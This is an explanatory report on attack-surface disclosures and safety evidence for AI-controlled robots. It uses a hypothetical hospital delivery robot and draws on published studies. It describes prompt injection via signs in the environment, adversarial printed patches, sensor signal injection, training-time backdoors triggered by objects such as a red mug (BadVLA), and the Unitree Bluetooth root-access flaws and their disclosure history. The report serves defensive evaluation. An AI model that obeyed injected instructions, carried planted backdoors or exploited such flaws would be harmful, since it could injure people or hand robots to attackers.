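# Attack-surface disclosure and evidence packages for AI-controlled robots and vehicles in safety-critical use

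## What a disclosure and an evidence package are, and why embodied AI raises the question

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a robot, a vehicle or another machine. An attack-surface disclosure is a structured statement about one such product. It lists the points where an adversary could first influence the product and, for each point, what the maker knows, has tested and has not tested. An evidence package contains the disclosure and the other documents, test results and arguments that a developer submits to support its claims about safety and security.

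Researchers in robot safety and security have called for such evidence before deployment, as have some policy writers, including Perlo and co-authors. In *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, for example, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) want robot models to expose decision traces suitable for regulatory review, and want test results to match regulators' risk categories. The full requirement is a proposal rather than current law, but its parts come from what regulators of medical devices, vehicles, aircraft and nuclear plants already ask for.

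### From camera to motor

*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "embodied AI" only for systems whose learned intelligence works in a closed loop with their surroundings, which excludes a factory arm that repeats a fixed program. In the loop, sensors detect the scene, software chooses a movement, motors carry it out, and the movement changes what the sensors detect next.

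A vision-language-action model (VLA) packs the middle of that loop into one neural network, which turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into robot movements. Li, Yin and colleagues describe its three usual parts. A visual encoder converts images into numerical features. A language backbone, which is a large language model of the kind behind chatbots, combines those features with the instruction. An action decoder converts the result into motor commands. Formally the whole thing is a conditional probability distribution,

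$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t},\, l),$$

where $a_t$ is the action at time $t$, $o_{\le t}$ is everything the robot has observed so far (images and, in some systems, its own joint positions), $l$ is the instruction and $\theta$ stands for the trained weights. Most VLAs learn by imitating recorded demonstrations.

Many of them also predict a "chunk" of future movements from a single observation of the scene. Liu and Thapa Magar (2026), in *When Delay Meets Drift*, ran a VLA called $\pi_{0.5}$ in simulation at 20 commands per second. The model produced 50 commands at a time and replanned after every ten. Computing one chunk took 221 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card. A robot built this way always acts on slightly outdated observations, which matters a good deal for testing.

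Older designs use a separate planner that writes out a list of steps, which a person or another program can check before anything moves. An end-to-end VLA may never produce such a list. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* that this leaves nearly all enforcement to the last stage, right before the motors. It also gives anyone assembling evidence fewer places to look inside the system.

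### A hospital delivery robot

Consider an imaginary but fairly ordinary wheeled robot with one arm that carries medicines, meals and laboratory samples between hospital wards. A vision-language-action model (VLA) controls both the driving and the arm. Part of the model runs on the maker's cloud service because many robot models are too large to run entirely on board (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*). The maker sends new software and new model weights over the network.

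Nurses and porters give the robot instructions, pharmacy staff load it, the hospital's technicians maintain it, and the manufacturer's engineers can access it remotely. A different and larger group of people is near it, including patients, some sedated or unsteady, as well as visitors, children and cleaners. Hardly any of them will have been trained with the robot. Some are strangers to the hospital, and Li, Yin and colleagues note that strangers around a service robot can rearrange the scene or give it misleading instructions on purpose.

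In the worst cases, the robot could knock over a frail patient, press its arm on someone hard enough to injure them, deliver the wrong drug to the wrong bed, or freeze across a corridor while an emergency team is trying to get through. Recordings from its cameras and microphones, which are among patients all day, could also leak. Sinha and colleagues recall a precedent from the home, where a Roomba vacuum cleaner recorded a woman on the toilet in 2020.

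### The terms

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *attack surface* in its security glossary as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or extract data. Liu, Guo and colleagues define it more narrowly for robots, as the earliest boundary at which an adversary can act directly on a piece of information in the system and make it untrustworthy. For the hospital robot, the signs on the ward walls and the update server are both such points.

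The narrower version usefully separates the place where an attack enters from the technique it uses. Suppose a visitor tapes up a note that reads "all deliveries to room 12". The camera and the text recognition both work, and the robot follows an instruction that the visitor had no authority to give. Now suppose the visitor tapes up a printed pattern that makes the vision system mistake one door for another. Both attacks use paper on a wall, but the note calls for a rule about whose instructions count, while the pattern calls for sturdier perception, and neither remedy helps with the other problem. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants during training and sets off later with a trigger. Even if the trigger is a red cup on a trolley, the attacker came in through the training data, and Liu, Guo and colleagues classify the attack there. A hospital that received only a list of techniques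 ("backdoors, prompt injection, patches") would still not know which points of entry to guard.

The attack surface also grows with what the machine can do. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) arranges systems on a scale from a face-recognition door lock, which can be attacked only through its sensor, to robots with arms, persistent memory and software tools. The delivery robot is well towards the far end of this scale.

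NIST's *vulnerability* entry defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a system, its procedures, its controls or its implementation that a threat source could exploit. The delivery robot has a vulnerability at the update server if it installs new model weights without checking who signed them.

A threat model is a statement of who might attack, with what access, knowledge and resources, and to what end. Researchers usually sort attackers by access, and Liu, Guo and colleagues give the common ladder:

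- A black-box attacker can talk to the robot, move objects around it and watch what happens.
- A gray-box attacker also knows something of the design, such as the list of skills the robot can call on.
- A white-box attacker has the model's weights, its training data or its internal signals.
- A system-level attacker can reach the network links, passwords or cloud interfaces.

Physical access is a separate consideration, because a printed patch is useless to someone who cannot enter the building. A threat model for the delivery robot has to be more specific than "hackers". One example is "a visitor with ten minutes in the corridor, a colour printer and no knowledge of the robot's AI model, who wants the robot to leave its route".

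The evidence package for this robot would hold the list of entry points, the threat models, the reports of attacks that testers tried on it, the records of its braking and contact-force tests, and the reasoning that connects these to the maker's claims. When that reasoning is laid out in full, it becomes a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), following a British defence standard, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Test reports with no argument connecting them are therefore not a safety case. For the delivery robot, part of the argument might be that it will not injure patients in ward corridors because a brake circuit independent of the VLA stops the wheels on contact, with the tests of that circuit as evidence.

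Safety traditionally concerns accidents, and security concerns deliberate attacks. Feng and colleagues use the example of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, to explain how embodied AI blurs this distinction. A hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same perception failure, and either can injure a patient in the corridor. The package still needs separate entries for accidents and attacks, because only an attacker deliberately looks for the weakest point.

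### Known from the literature, or measured on the product

Suppose a university group shows that a printed patch makes a tabletop robot arm miss its target, and the arm uses the same family of VLA as a delivery robot. The result makes the weakness plausible in the delivery robot but does not establish it, because the cameras and lighting are different, the maker has trained the model further on its own data, and there may be a collision check between the model and the motors. Liu, Guo and colleagues observe that many attacks that get a model to accept a malicious instruction have no physical effect, because the object is out of reach, a collision constraint intervenes, or the robot lacks the skill to carry out the instruction. Much of the literature also rests on simulation, which tends to idealise vision, communication delays and the behaviour of safety stops. A finding like the patch result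 should be called a *literature-grounded vulnerability*, meaning a weakness that published work has shown on a comparable system but that nobody has yet tested on the product in question.

*Validated robustness* is resistance measured on the exact product version, against a stated attacker, under stated conditions. If the maker tries 200 printed patches on version 4.2 of the robot in a real corridor and it never leaves its route, the test shows validated robustness only for those patches, that version and that corridor. The university's result remains valid. Another patch might work, and an attacker who has studied the defence might succeed. The published attack is therefore not a test of the robot, but the maker cannot answer it with a test of something else.

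How narrow a test result can be is clear from the rest of Liu and Thapa Magar's experiment. They varied two things, the angle of the main camera and the delay before the robot acts on what it has seen, over 4,000 simulated episodes of tabletop tasks. They counted a safety violation whenever the robot shoved an uninvolved object more than 2 centimetres, or pressed on such an object, a fixture or the table with more than 150 newtons. With the camera where it had been in training, a delay of 400 milliseconds raised the violation rate from 4.5% to 8%. With the camera turned by 60 degrees, the same delay raised it from 21.5% to 58.5%. To separate out the joint effect they used the standard interaction contrast. Writing $R(E,C)$ for the violation rate under camera shift $E$ and delay $C$, with 0 for the normal condition,

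$$I = R(E,C) - R(E,0) - R(0,C) + R(0,0),$$

which here comes to 0.585 − 0.215 − 0.080 + 0.045 = 0.335. The combination added 33.5 percentage points of risk (95% confidence interval 25 to 43) beyond the sum of the two effects taken singly. Their explanation is that each disturbance uses up part of a safety margin, and nothing visibly bad happens until the margin is gone.

This result comes from one model on one set of simulated tasks, with artificial delay and no attacker, so it is not an estimate for any real robot. But the difficulty it exposes is general. The maker of the delivery robot could test a camera knocked askew on a fast computer, then test a slow network with the camera straight, and pass both tests while knowing very little about how the robot behaves when both faults occur together. Someone able to congest the hospital's wireless link could cause that combination by slowing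 the network when the camera is already askew.

A robustness figure must also be tied to a hazard before it counts as evidence of safety. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) insist on this in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, and although their survey doesn't cover deliberate attacks, the rule applies to them too. For example, a hospital told that a robot reached the right door in 95% of runs with a patch in view still needs to know whether the robot stopped safely or hit somebody's bed in the other 5%. Only a test that records collisions and contact forces can show this.

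Of the 58 published attacks that Liu, Guo and colleagues catalogued, only two enter through a robot's memory, retrieved documents or similar context. They state that such counts reflect research attention, not danger. Attacks on images and movements are popular partly because they are easier to score, while memory, cloud interfaces and communication between robots may matter a great deal in real deployments. If the delivery robot keeps a memory of past errands and no one has attacked it, the disclosure should say "untested", because "no known attacks", though true, would mislead most readers.

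### What physical action changes

A chatbot's maker can filter out a harmful answer before the reader sees it, or withdraw it later. Sinha and colleagues point out that an attack on a chatbot typically yields harmful text or images, whereas an attack on a robot can cause property damage or bodily injury. Some of that harm is irreversible. The usual software practice of releasing a product, watching for problems and patching them is therefore riskier for robots, because a problem may injure someone before it is fixed. Safety thus depends more on evidence gathered before release.

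Defences also have to keep pace with the machine. At 20 commands a second, there are 50 milliseconds between commands, which is too short for a large model to reason carefully about consequences. *EnvTrap*, a 2026 paper on hazards that arise from a robot's surroundings, describes a safety model that predicts the physical effects of a proposed action. The model runs alongside the robot's control loop because running it inside the loop would delay real-time movement. The safety gate acts between actions, so it can block the next one but can't stop one already under way. The design therefore also calls for a check before any irreversible action, which assumes that the system can tell in advance which actions are irreversible. Liu, Guo and colleagues favour layers: fast geometric checks enforce hard limits at every step, and slower reasoning models audit less often. With either design, the package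 has to report how long the defence takes and how often it stops the robot needlessly, since a delivery robot that keeps halting in a hospital corridor is itself a hazard.

Small errors also build up over a task. A slightly wrong movement changes the camera's view, which affects the next decision, and the drift can grow without any single step looking alarming. Kim and colleagues add that an early mistake can have no visible effect until the robot touches something. The delivery robot might misread a bed number at the pharmacy, drive correctly for six minutes and go wrong only when its arm holds out the tray. A test that scores single images, or the first few seconds of a run, would pass the robot.

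Finally, many machines may run the same model. Li, Yin and colleagues warn of correlated errors across a fleet that shares one checkpoint (a saved set of trained weights). If a hospital group runs forty delivery robots on one checkpoint, a sign that fools one of them will probably fool the others under similar conditions, and an attacker who corrupts the update server reaches all forty at once. The maker would also use remote updates to repair the robots, but each update risks what Li, Yin and colleagues call safety drift, in which safe behaviour degrades unnoticed until something fails. A test in which version 4.2 withstood 200 patches therefore doesn't show that version 4.3 would withstand them.

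## Published attacks on robot models and what they establish

Liu, Guo and colleagues at Wuhan University collected 58 records of attacks, 30 of them from 2026, and 61 of defences up to 15 August 2026, mostly for robots that run on large AI models. A company preparing a disclosure can use their survey as a list of places to look for weaknesses. To judge how its own robot would fare, the company would need the details of the individual studies, which differ greatly in what they measured and which systems they tested.

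### Where each attack comes in

The survey describes an attack by the trust boundary it compromises first ($B_0$), its mechanism ($M$), its path through later components ($P$) and its final effect ($E$).

$$\mathcal{A} = \langle B_0, M, P, E \rangle$$

Only $B_0$ determines the attack surface. In the example of the note taped to a hospital wall that sends the delivery robot to room 12, $B_0$ is the readable text in the corridor, $M$ is prompt injection (planting an instruction where the model will read it), $P$ runs from the plan to the movement commands, and $E$ is a tray of medicines in the wrong room. The survey does not class this as an attack on execution because the attacker never touched the wheels, even though they carried out the error.

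For doubtful cases, there are twelve yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, starting with tampering before deployment and ending with the motors. The first "yes" determines the entry point. This rule is hardest to apply to end-to-end VLAs, because perception and action share one network, and Liu, Guo and colleagues admit that their coding of these cases involves judgement.

| Attack surface | What the attacker touches | Attacks (of 58) | Defences (of 61) |
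|---|---|---|---|
| Model, data and supply chain | Training data, model weights or bought-in components, before the robot enters use | 16 | 12 |
| User instruction | The spoken or typed commands that the robot accepts as its task | 15 | 8 |
| Context and memory | Past conversations, stored experience, retrieved documents, replies from software tools | 2 | 2 |
| Physical semantic environment | Signs, labels and screens that the robot reads correctly but should not obey | 10 | 5 |
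| Perception and sensors | Raw images, sound or laser readings, including patterns printed to mislead a camera | 29 | 20 |
| World state | The robot's record of its own position, its joints and the objects around it | 4 | 8 |
| Internal reasoning | Written intermediate reasoning and the model's internal signals | 12 | 10 |
| Task planning | Goals, routes and the order of steps | 17 | 22 |
| Action interface | The code, skill calls and movement commands that turn a decision into motion | 29 | 46 |
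| Middleware and networks | Messaging software, network links, passwords and cloud services | 6 | 2 |
| Other robots | Messages and memory that robots share | 4 | 4 |
| Execution control | Motor commands, trajectories and the stop function | 5 | 18 |

These counts are less strict than the rule behind them, because a record appears in every row its attack touches, including downstream ones. The attack column therefore adds up to 149, and the average record appears in two or three rows. All 29 records under "action interface" also appear in at least one other row, so a manufacturer can't use the table to determine how many attacks *entered* through the action interface, though a quick reading would suggest that half did.

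Three-quarters of the defences (46 of 61) cover the action interface, towards the end of the chain, where a check can still block a dangerous movement whatever caused it. But such a check may not detect a forged map or a false message from another robot if the resulting movement looks normal. Middleware and networks have two defences for six attacks, the lowest ratio in the table. Several of the flaws that researchers found in Unitree's commercial robots in 2025 and 2026 belong in that row. They are one reason to take seriously the survey's warning that paper counts measure research attention, not risk.

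### How many of the attacks reached a real robot

The survey's appendix records where researchers tested each attack. In the figures below, an attack counts as tested on a real robot if its entry lists a real or mobile robot, even if it also lists simulation. An attack counts as simulation-only if its entry lists simulation but no physical test, even if the entry adds a remark such as "physically realizable".

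| Test setting in the entry | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Simulation only | 26 |
| Real or mobile robot | 17 |
| Other physical or partial real-world tests | 8 |
| System experiments, offline evaluation or unclear | 7 |

Of the 58 entries, 25 had some kind of physical test, and 17, fewer than a third, name a robot. That 17 may be too high. The survey codes *BadVLA*, a backdoor study discussed below, as "simulation + real robot", but the paper's experimental setup names only two simulation environments. The entries also omit the number of physical trials and whether the robot's normal safeguards were on, and a single filmed demonstration gets the same label as a long series of measured runs.

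### A changed plan and a changed room

An attack on a robot has to get through several stages. The model must accept the malicious aim, the plan must change, the system must turn the plan into commands it can execute, and the physical world must end up as the attacker wanted. Liu, Guo and colleagues propose separate success rates for planning and execution. Suppose testers run $N$ tasks. The plan meets the attacker's goal in $n_{\text{plan}}$ of them, and the final physical state meets it in $n_{\text{final}}$. Then

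$$\text{P-ASR} = \frac{n_{\text{plan}}}{N}, \qquad \text{E-ASR} = \frac{n_{\text{final}}}{N}.$$

P-ASR is the attack success rate for planning, and E-ASR the one for execution.

Say the testers try the room-12 note 100 times. In 60 runs, the robot's plan includes room 12. The robot reaches the room in 15 of those runs, and in the other 45 a locked door, a battery limit or a collision check stops it. P-ASR is therefore 60% and E-ASR is 15%, a gap of 45 percentage points. The ratio E-ASR/P-ASR, a rough measure of how often a planning failure leads to the physical action, is 0.25. A paper could truthfully report either 60% or 15% as its attack success rate.

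Execution success doesn't measure harm, though. If the robot hits a patient's bed on its way to room 12 and stops, the run counts as a failed attack because the attacker's goal was to reach the room, even though the hospital would count the collision as harm. P-ASR can't be computed for an end-to-end VLA that never writes out a plan, so the tester has to rely on the final state.

Many studies of VLAs count an attack as successful whenever the robot fails its task, whether it halts safely or throws a cup. In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguished unsafe behaviour from safe failure. They placed one hazardous or fragile object in an otherwise normal simulated scene, left the instruction unchanged and made sure the task was still possible. They then adjusted the object's position, up to ten times, until the robot did something unsafe, such as damaging the object or misusing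 a dangerous item.

Across six models, the average rate of unsafe behaviour ranged from 64.9% for OpenVLA, an older open-source model, to 95.5% for the much stronger $\pi_{0.5}$. Most of the unsafe behaviour happened while the robot was completing its task or at least handling the right objects. OpenVLA probably had a lower rate partly because it was worse at the tasks and so less often reached the point where a complicated hazard could arise. These rates come from a deliberate search for bad arrangements, so they don't estimate how often one would occur by chance, but they do show that the task success rate can be a very poor guide to danger.

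### Ordinary disturbances, with no attacker

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, found large failures without using an adversary. They tested ten models, several of them variants of one another, on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. They changed one condition at a time: the layout of objects, the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the light, the background or the noise in the image. Some models' success rates fell from about 95% to below 30%.

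The differences between models are at least as informative as the worst cases. Under standard conditions, UniVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and $\pi_0$ scored within three percentage points of each other. When the camera moved, UniVLA fell from 95.2% to 4.3%, while OpenVLA-OFT fell from 97.1% to 59.7%. With a different starting pose, $\pi_0$ fell from 94.2% to 6.6%.

Changes in wording did comparatively little damage because the models had largely learned which movement goes with which scene. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, it did about as well as before on one of the four groups of tasks. When they changed the instruction from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, success dropped nearly to zero, and the models still tended to go for the soup. A robot like this could pass a test against malicious instructions because it was not following instructions,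 so a test of the instruction surface needs to include legitimate changes of instruction as a control.

Disturbances can also enter after the model has decided what to do. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 kinds of perturbation in images, instructions, surroundings and actions, again in LIBERO, and found models least robust to perturbed actions. With random noise in the movement commands at 2.5% of the permitted maximum, $\pi_0$ succeeded 52.4% of the time, and at 5% it failed completely. Such noise represents worn actuators and unexpected bumps as much as an attack.

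The two studies rank two related models in opposite orders of robustness. Guo and colleagues put $\pi_0$ ahead of $\pi_0$-FAST by 5.1 percentage points, while a simple mean over the seven conditions in *LIBERO-Plus* gives about 56% for $\pi_0$ and 63% for $\pi_0$-FAST. The results are compatible because the studies used different disturbances, and *LIBERO-Plus* includes the camera shift that $\pi_0$ handles badly. A maker who chose a base model for its robustness would therefore need to state which disturbances it is robust to.

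### Printed patches

A patch is a printed pattern intended to mislead a model that sees it through a camera. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) tested one on a physical robot whose model was a black box to the attacker, and the robot failed its task on every attempt. The paper presents this result as a qualitative demonstration. It also explains that patches generally have less effect on real robots than in simulation because a real robot smooths its trajectory and its mechanics can partly absorb a bad decision.

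In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) later compared that attack with their own on other models. The success rates below come from simulation, despite the word "physical" in the paper's subtitle. The two models are world action models, which are related to VLAs but also predict how the scene will develop. Each figure is the percentage of tasks completed over 400 episodes, so a lower number means a more effective attack.

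| Model | No patch | Random pattern | 2025 patch | 2026 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5 | 62.25 | 48.75 | 35.25 |
| LaWAM | 99.0 | 92.25 | 81.0 | 41.75 |

The attacker who made the 2026 patch had full access to FastWAM but used no weights, internal signals or trial-run feedback from LaWAM. The last figure in the lower row therefore measures transfer between models. The attacker also had the simulator's camera parameters, depth data and object positions, which is more information than a hospital visitor with a colour printer would have.

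The random pattern deserves more attention than it usually gets. On FastWAM, a random printed square lowered the success rate by 33 percentage points, more than half the drop caused by the 2026 patch. On LaWAM it lowered the rate by about seven points. *VLAGuard* (2026) includes a similar control for OpenVLA, which failed 23.2% of simulated tasks with no patch, 49.5% with a random one and all of them with an optimised one. Without the random control, a tester would blame a skilled attacker for a good deal of damage that a hospital poster could cause by accident, and for the delivery robot the poster may be the more urgent problem.

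Liu, Lin and colleagues tested a rival method alongside their own. Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully, so the 81% in the table may make LaWAM look somewhat better than it is.

### Signals sent into a sensor

An attacker can also send a signal straight into a sensor without changing the scene. *Phantom Menace*, a 2026 study, does this to VLAs. The survey by Liu, Guo and colleagues places the attack under both perception and execution control. It lists tests in simulation and on a real robot, and a companion defence that trains the model on disturbed signals. The survey gives no success rates for the attack, so it supports the claim that the route exists but provides little evidence of how often it would work.

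*LIBERO-Plus* gives a rough idea of how much the loss of a camera matters. Fei and colleagues replaced the main camera's images with black frames and left the robot's wrist camera working. Three models still completed 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of tasks. With both cameras black, success fell to nearly zero. A crafted signal might do more harm than a black frame by producing a plausible but false image. Even so, the maker of the delivery robot can use this result to ask whether one signal could reach both cameras at once.

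This kind of vulnerability depends on the hardware at least as much as on the model. Two robots with the same VLA but different cameras may respond quite differently to the same light. A published result on the camera module the delivery robot uses could be relevant even if the tested system ran an unrelated AI model.

### Backdoors

In *BadVLA* (2025), the attacker is a company or contractor that trains the model for someone else. This attacker has full access to the model's weights during training but can't change its architecture or touch the robot afterwards. The study used four variants of OpenVLA in LIBERO, and SpatialVLA in a second simulator. The triggers were a block of pixels, a red mug and a red stick.

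Without a trigger, the backdoored OpenVLA models completed 93.3% to 100% of tasks, compared with 95% to 98.3% for the clean models. In one case, with a mug as the trigger, the backdoored model scored slightly higher than the clean one. These models would almost certainly have passed an ordinary acceptance test. With a trigger in view, they completed no tasks in ten of the twelve combinations of trigger and task group, and 5% of tasks in the other two.

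*BadVLA* reports "attack success rates" near 100%, but its formula is not the usual share of attempts that reach a goal:

$$\text{ASR} = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{b_0}{c_0}\left(1 - \frac{b_1}{c_1}\right)\right\}.$$

$b$ is the backdoored model's task success rate and $c$ is the clean model's. The subscript 1 marks runs with the trigger in view, and 0 marks runs without it. With the pixel block as the trigger on the longest tasks, the backdoored model scored 0% with the trigger and 95.0% without it, while the clean model scored 96.7% in both conditions. The formula gives $95.0/96.7\times(1-0)$, or 98.2%. Every triggered run failed, so the missing 1.8% reflects only the backdoored model's slightly lower success rate without the trigger. On one SpatialVLA task the result is 87.5% for the same reason. The success rates there are all multiples of ten, which suggests about ten runs per task.

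When triggered, the robot in *BadVLA* moves incoherently and fails its task, rather than carrying out a harmful action chosen by the attacker. Such movement could still injure someone in a hospital ward, but *BadVLA* measured task failure, not injury, so its results can't be used as a rate of harm.

A backdoor finding shows that a contractor could plant a backdoor in a new product's model and that normal performance tests would miss it. OpenVLA as its developers released it does not have this weakness, because somebody has to plant it. Another hundred successful deliveries would therefore add very little evidence that the delivery robot is free of a backdoor. The useful reply from its maker is a record of who trained the model, on what data, and how the maker checked the weights it received.

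### When a published result carries over

Suppose the delivery robot's maker started from a public VLA, trained it further on hospital data, mounted one camera on a mast and another at the wrist, and added a collision check between the model and the motors. The maker has tested none of the attacks above. How worried should a hospital be?

A shared base model is a reason for concern. Li, Yin and colleagues note that most VLAs inherit a visual encoder trained on internet images, which developers typically freeze or adjust only lightly. An image that misleads the encoder in one robot may therefore mislead it in another, whatever the rest of the model has learned. The language part is often an open-source language model, and its known weaknesses also carry over into the robot model.

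But results for one model may not hold for a close relative. *LIBERO-Plus* reports that, with the camera moved, OpenVLA completed 1.1% of tasks and OpenVLA-OFT, a modified version of it, completed 59.7%. Without its wrist camera, OpenVLA-OFT completed 16.8%, so much of the gap seems to come from the extra camera. Similar sensors in similar positions are therefore at least as important as a shared model when applying one robot's results to another. The delivery robot's wrist camera helps when it picks things up, but presumably not much while it is driving with its arm folded.

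How a model produces movements also affects its vulnerability to attack. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) reports that attacks written for OpenVLA, which picks each movement from a fixed set of steps, cannot run directly against $\pi_0$, which generates continuous chunks of motion. Under one such attack in simulation, OpenVLA's success rate ranged from 0% to 7% across four groups of tasks, and $\pi_0$'s from 8% to 40%. So the different design preserved some performance, but hardly enough to rely on.

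Attacker access is easy to underestimate. *Manipulation Facing Threats* (2024) found that patches grew more effective as the attacker knew more about the model. If a maker builds its robot's model on public weights, anyone can download a close relative and prepare an attack on that, even if the final weights are secret. The attacker who never saw inside LaWAM was in this position. A maker might still say that outsiders have only black-box access to its robot, but that description leaves out the related models they can practise on.

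Another question is physical realizability, meaning whether the attack works in a real building. A patch has to keep working as the angle, distance and light change, people walk in front of it and the camera adjusts its exposure. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* that the same disturbance can be harmless in one arrangement of robot and objects and hazardous in another. Conditions in the tabletop studies are easier for the attacker. In the comparison on FastWAM and LaWAM, the patch stayed in a fixed place on the table for the whole task, while a delivery robot would pass a patch on the corridor wall in a few seconds. The tabletop results are therefore weaker evidence about attacks on a robot while it is driving, but this difference matters much less during the minute or so when the robot stands at a pharmacy counter and loads its tray.

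Safeguards between the model and the motors weaken the inference further, provided they don't share the model's vulnerability. Liu, Guo and colleagues warn that a monitor may repeat the original error if it comes from the same model family or relies on the same corrupted information about the world. A safeguard may also protect against fewer problems than it appears to. Guo and colleagues tested BYOVLA, a method that cleans up distracting parts of the image. It raised success by an average of 4 percentage points under visual disturbances and did not raise it under the other kinds. The delivery robot's collision check should count for more than that as protection against crashes, but it does not protect against delivering the wrong drug.

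A patch attack on this robot's arm at the counter is therefore a plausible weakness that someone should test. The tabletop results are weaker evidence about the corridor. Grading of the evidence should not treat a weak transfer result as a sign of strength. Differences between products make a published attack less likely to work unchanged, but an attacker can change it. LaWAM completed 81% of its tasks against the 2025 patch, a result a maker might have called robust, but only 41.75% against the next patch.

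## The Unitree robot vulnerabilities of 2025 and 2026

An attacker who controls a robot's main computer can replace the AI model or send their own movement commands, so they don't need a printed patch. Between April 2025 and August 2026, several groups of researchers found ways to gain that control over robots from Unitree, a Chinese company whose four-legged and humanoid machines are cheap enough for many university laboratories. Most of the flaws were in Bluetooth setup, cloud accounts and firmware (the software a maker installs in a device), which studies of the AI models that control robots seldom examine.

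### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company that can fix it and sets a deadline. The company confirms the flaw, fixes it and sends the fix to owners, and then the finder, the company or both publish the details. The private period keeps the details from attackers while owners have no fix, and the deadline gives the company a reason to hurry. Hackaday's *Unitree Humanoid Robot Exploit Looks Like a Bad One* (2025) describes the ideal as a manufacturer that responds, communicates and fixes the problem.

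The company's side of this can be simple. UBTECH, another robot maker, promises in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* to acknowledge a report within five working days and give it a tracking number.

### The first reports and UniPwn

In the spring of 2025, researchers revealed a backdoor in the Go1, an older Unitree robot dog. Unitree replied on 1 April that its newer models, including the Go2 and the humanoids, had a "more secure upgraded version" and were not affected (Axios, *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*, 2025). On 14 April, the security researcher Andreas Makris found a different way to gain access to the newer models.

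These robots use Bluetooth to receive the name and password of the owner's Wi-Fi network. Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Unitree Robot BLE Service Command Injection Analysis*, describe three weaknesses in that step:

- Every robot used the same encryption key, so anyone who extracted it once could communicate with all of them.
- The login check accepted a fixed word, the same on every machine.
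- The robot passed the Wi-Fi details to its operating system without checking whether they contained commands.

Together, these let a stranger within Bluetooth range run commands with root privileges, meaning full control of the robot's computer.

Kevin Finisterre contacted Unitree on 14 May through LinkedIn, a public code repository and an email to thirteen addresses, several of them for sales, marketing or human resources. Two weeks later Unitree created an address for security reports. The company declined an in-person demonstration and a request to lend the researchers a robot. On 20 July it acknowledged known vulnerabilities in the G1 humanoid but wrote that fixes would "require full system iteration taking quarters or years". The researchers heard nothing after 25 July. Makris had already posted the shared keys on X in July. On 20 September, 129 days after Finisterre's first message,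 the researchers published the full attack under the name UniPwn.

This history comes from the researchers, and it isn't entirely consistent. In one part of their write-up they complain that Unitree gave no acknowledgement or timeline for a repair, but in another they quote the July reply, which gave both, though vaguely. The write-up doesn't record an agreed deadline or any date on which Unitree received the full technical details. Finisterre also used some of the correspondence to press Unitree about an open-source licence. So the record doesn't prove that Unitree had everything it needed for a repair and ignored it. But by July the company knew that the G1 had security flaws, and it had neither a repair nor a date for one.

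Coordinated disclosure failed here at almost every step. The researchers at first had no proper channel for reporting the flaws, the two sides never agreed on a timetable, and publication informed attackers and owners at the same time, while the robots were still vulnerable. Owners could do little to protect themselves. In IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot security company Alias Robotics, advised them to use an isolated Wi-Fi network and disable Bluetooth, but added that they would have to hack the robot to secure it properly. Makris also said that he had tried to warn the police in Nottinghamshire, who were testing a Go2, and that they had ignored him.

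The flaws received four entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. CVE-2025-35027 and CVE-2025-60017 cover unchecked input in two separate scripts, CVE-2025-60250 covers the shared key, and CVE-2025-60251 covers the fixed login word. AHA!, a hackers' group in Austin, issued the first entry. Its advisory, *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), rates the flaw's severity at 7.3 out of 10, on the assumption that the attacker has already logged in. The advisory calls that assumption somewhat misleading because the shared key makes the login trivial to bypass, so a buyer who read only the score would underestimate the danger.

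On 29 September Unitree announced that it had completed "the majority of the fixes" and would release them soon. On 7 October AHA! confirmed that recent updates did not repair CVE-2025-35027. Both statements could be true, since robots remain vulnerable until they receive the finished fix.

### Which models, and whether they infect each other

Makris and Finisterre list four affected models: the Go2 and B2 quadrupeds and the G1 and H1 humanoids. AHA! names tested firmware versions only for the Go2 and the G1. The B2 and the H1 very probably have the flaw too because, according to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD, 2025), all Unitree models use firmware from one codebase. This is an inference from shared code, but it is much more reliable than inferring that a flaw in one robot's AI model also exists in another's.

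The researchers also called the attack "wormable", meaning that an infected robot could search for others within Bluetooth range and infect them without human help. This is plausible, since the robot has a Bluetooth radio and a computer that could run the attack. But the proof of concept they describe runs from a computer or phone and can reboot a robot, open remote login or run other commands. Neither their write-up nor AHA!'s advisory reports an experiment in which one robot infected another, and AHA! introduces the possibility with the word "imagine".

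### What the G1 transmitted

Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, examined what a G1 sends to outside servers. On 9 September 2025 they recorded ten minutes of its traffic before it was encrypted. Every 300 seconds the robot sent a status report of about 4.5 kilobytes, listing its battery state, orientation, the torque and temperature of every joint, running services and memory use. It sent these reports without notifying the operator, which they argue breaches European privacy law.

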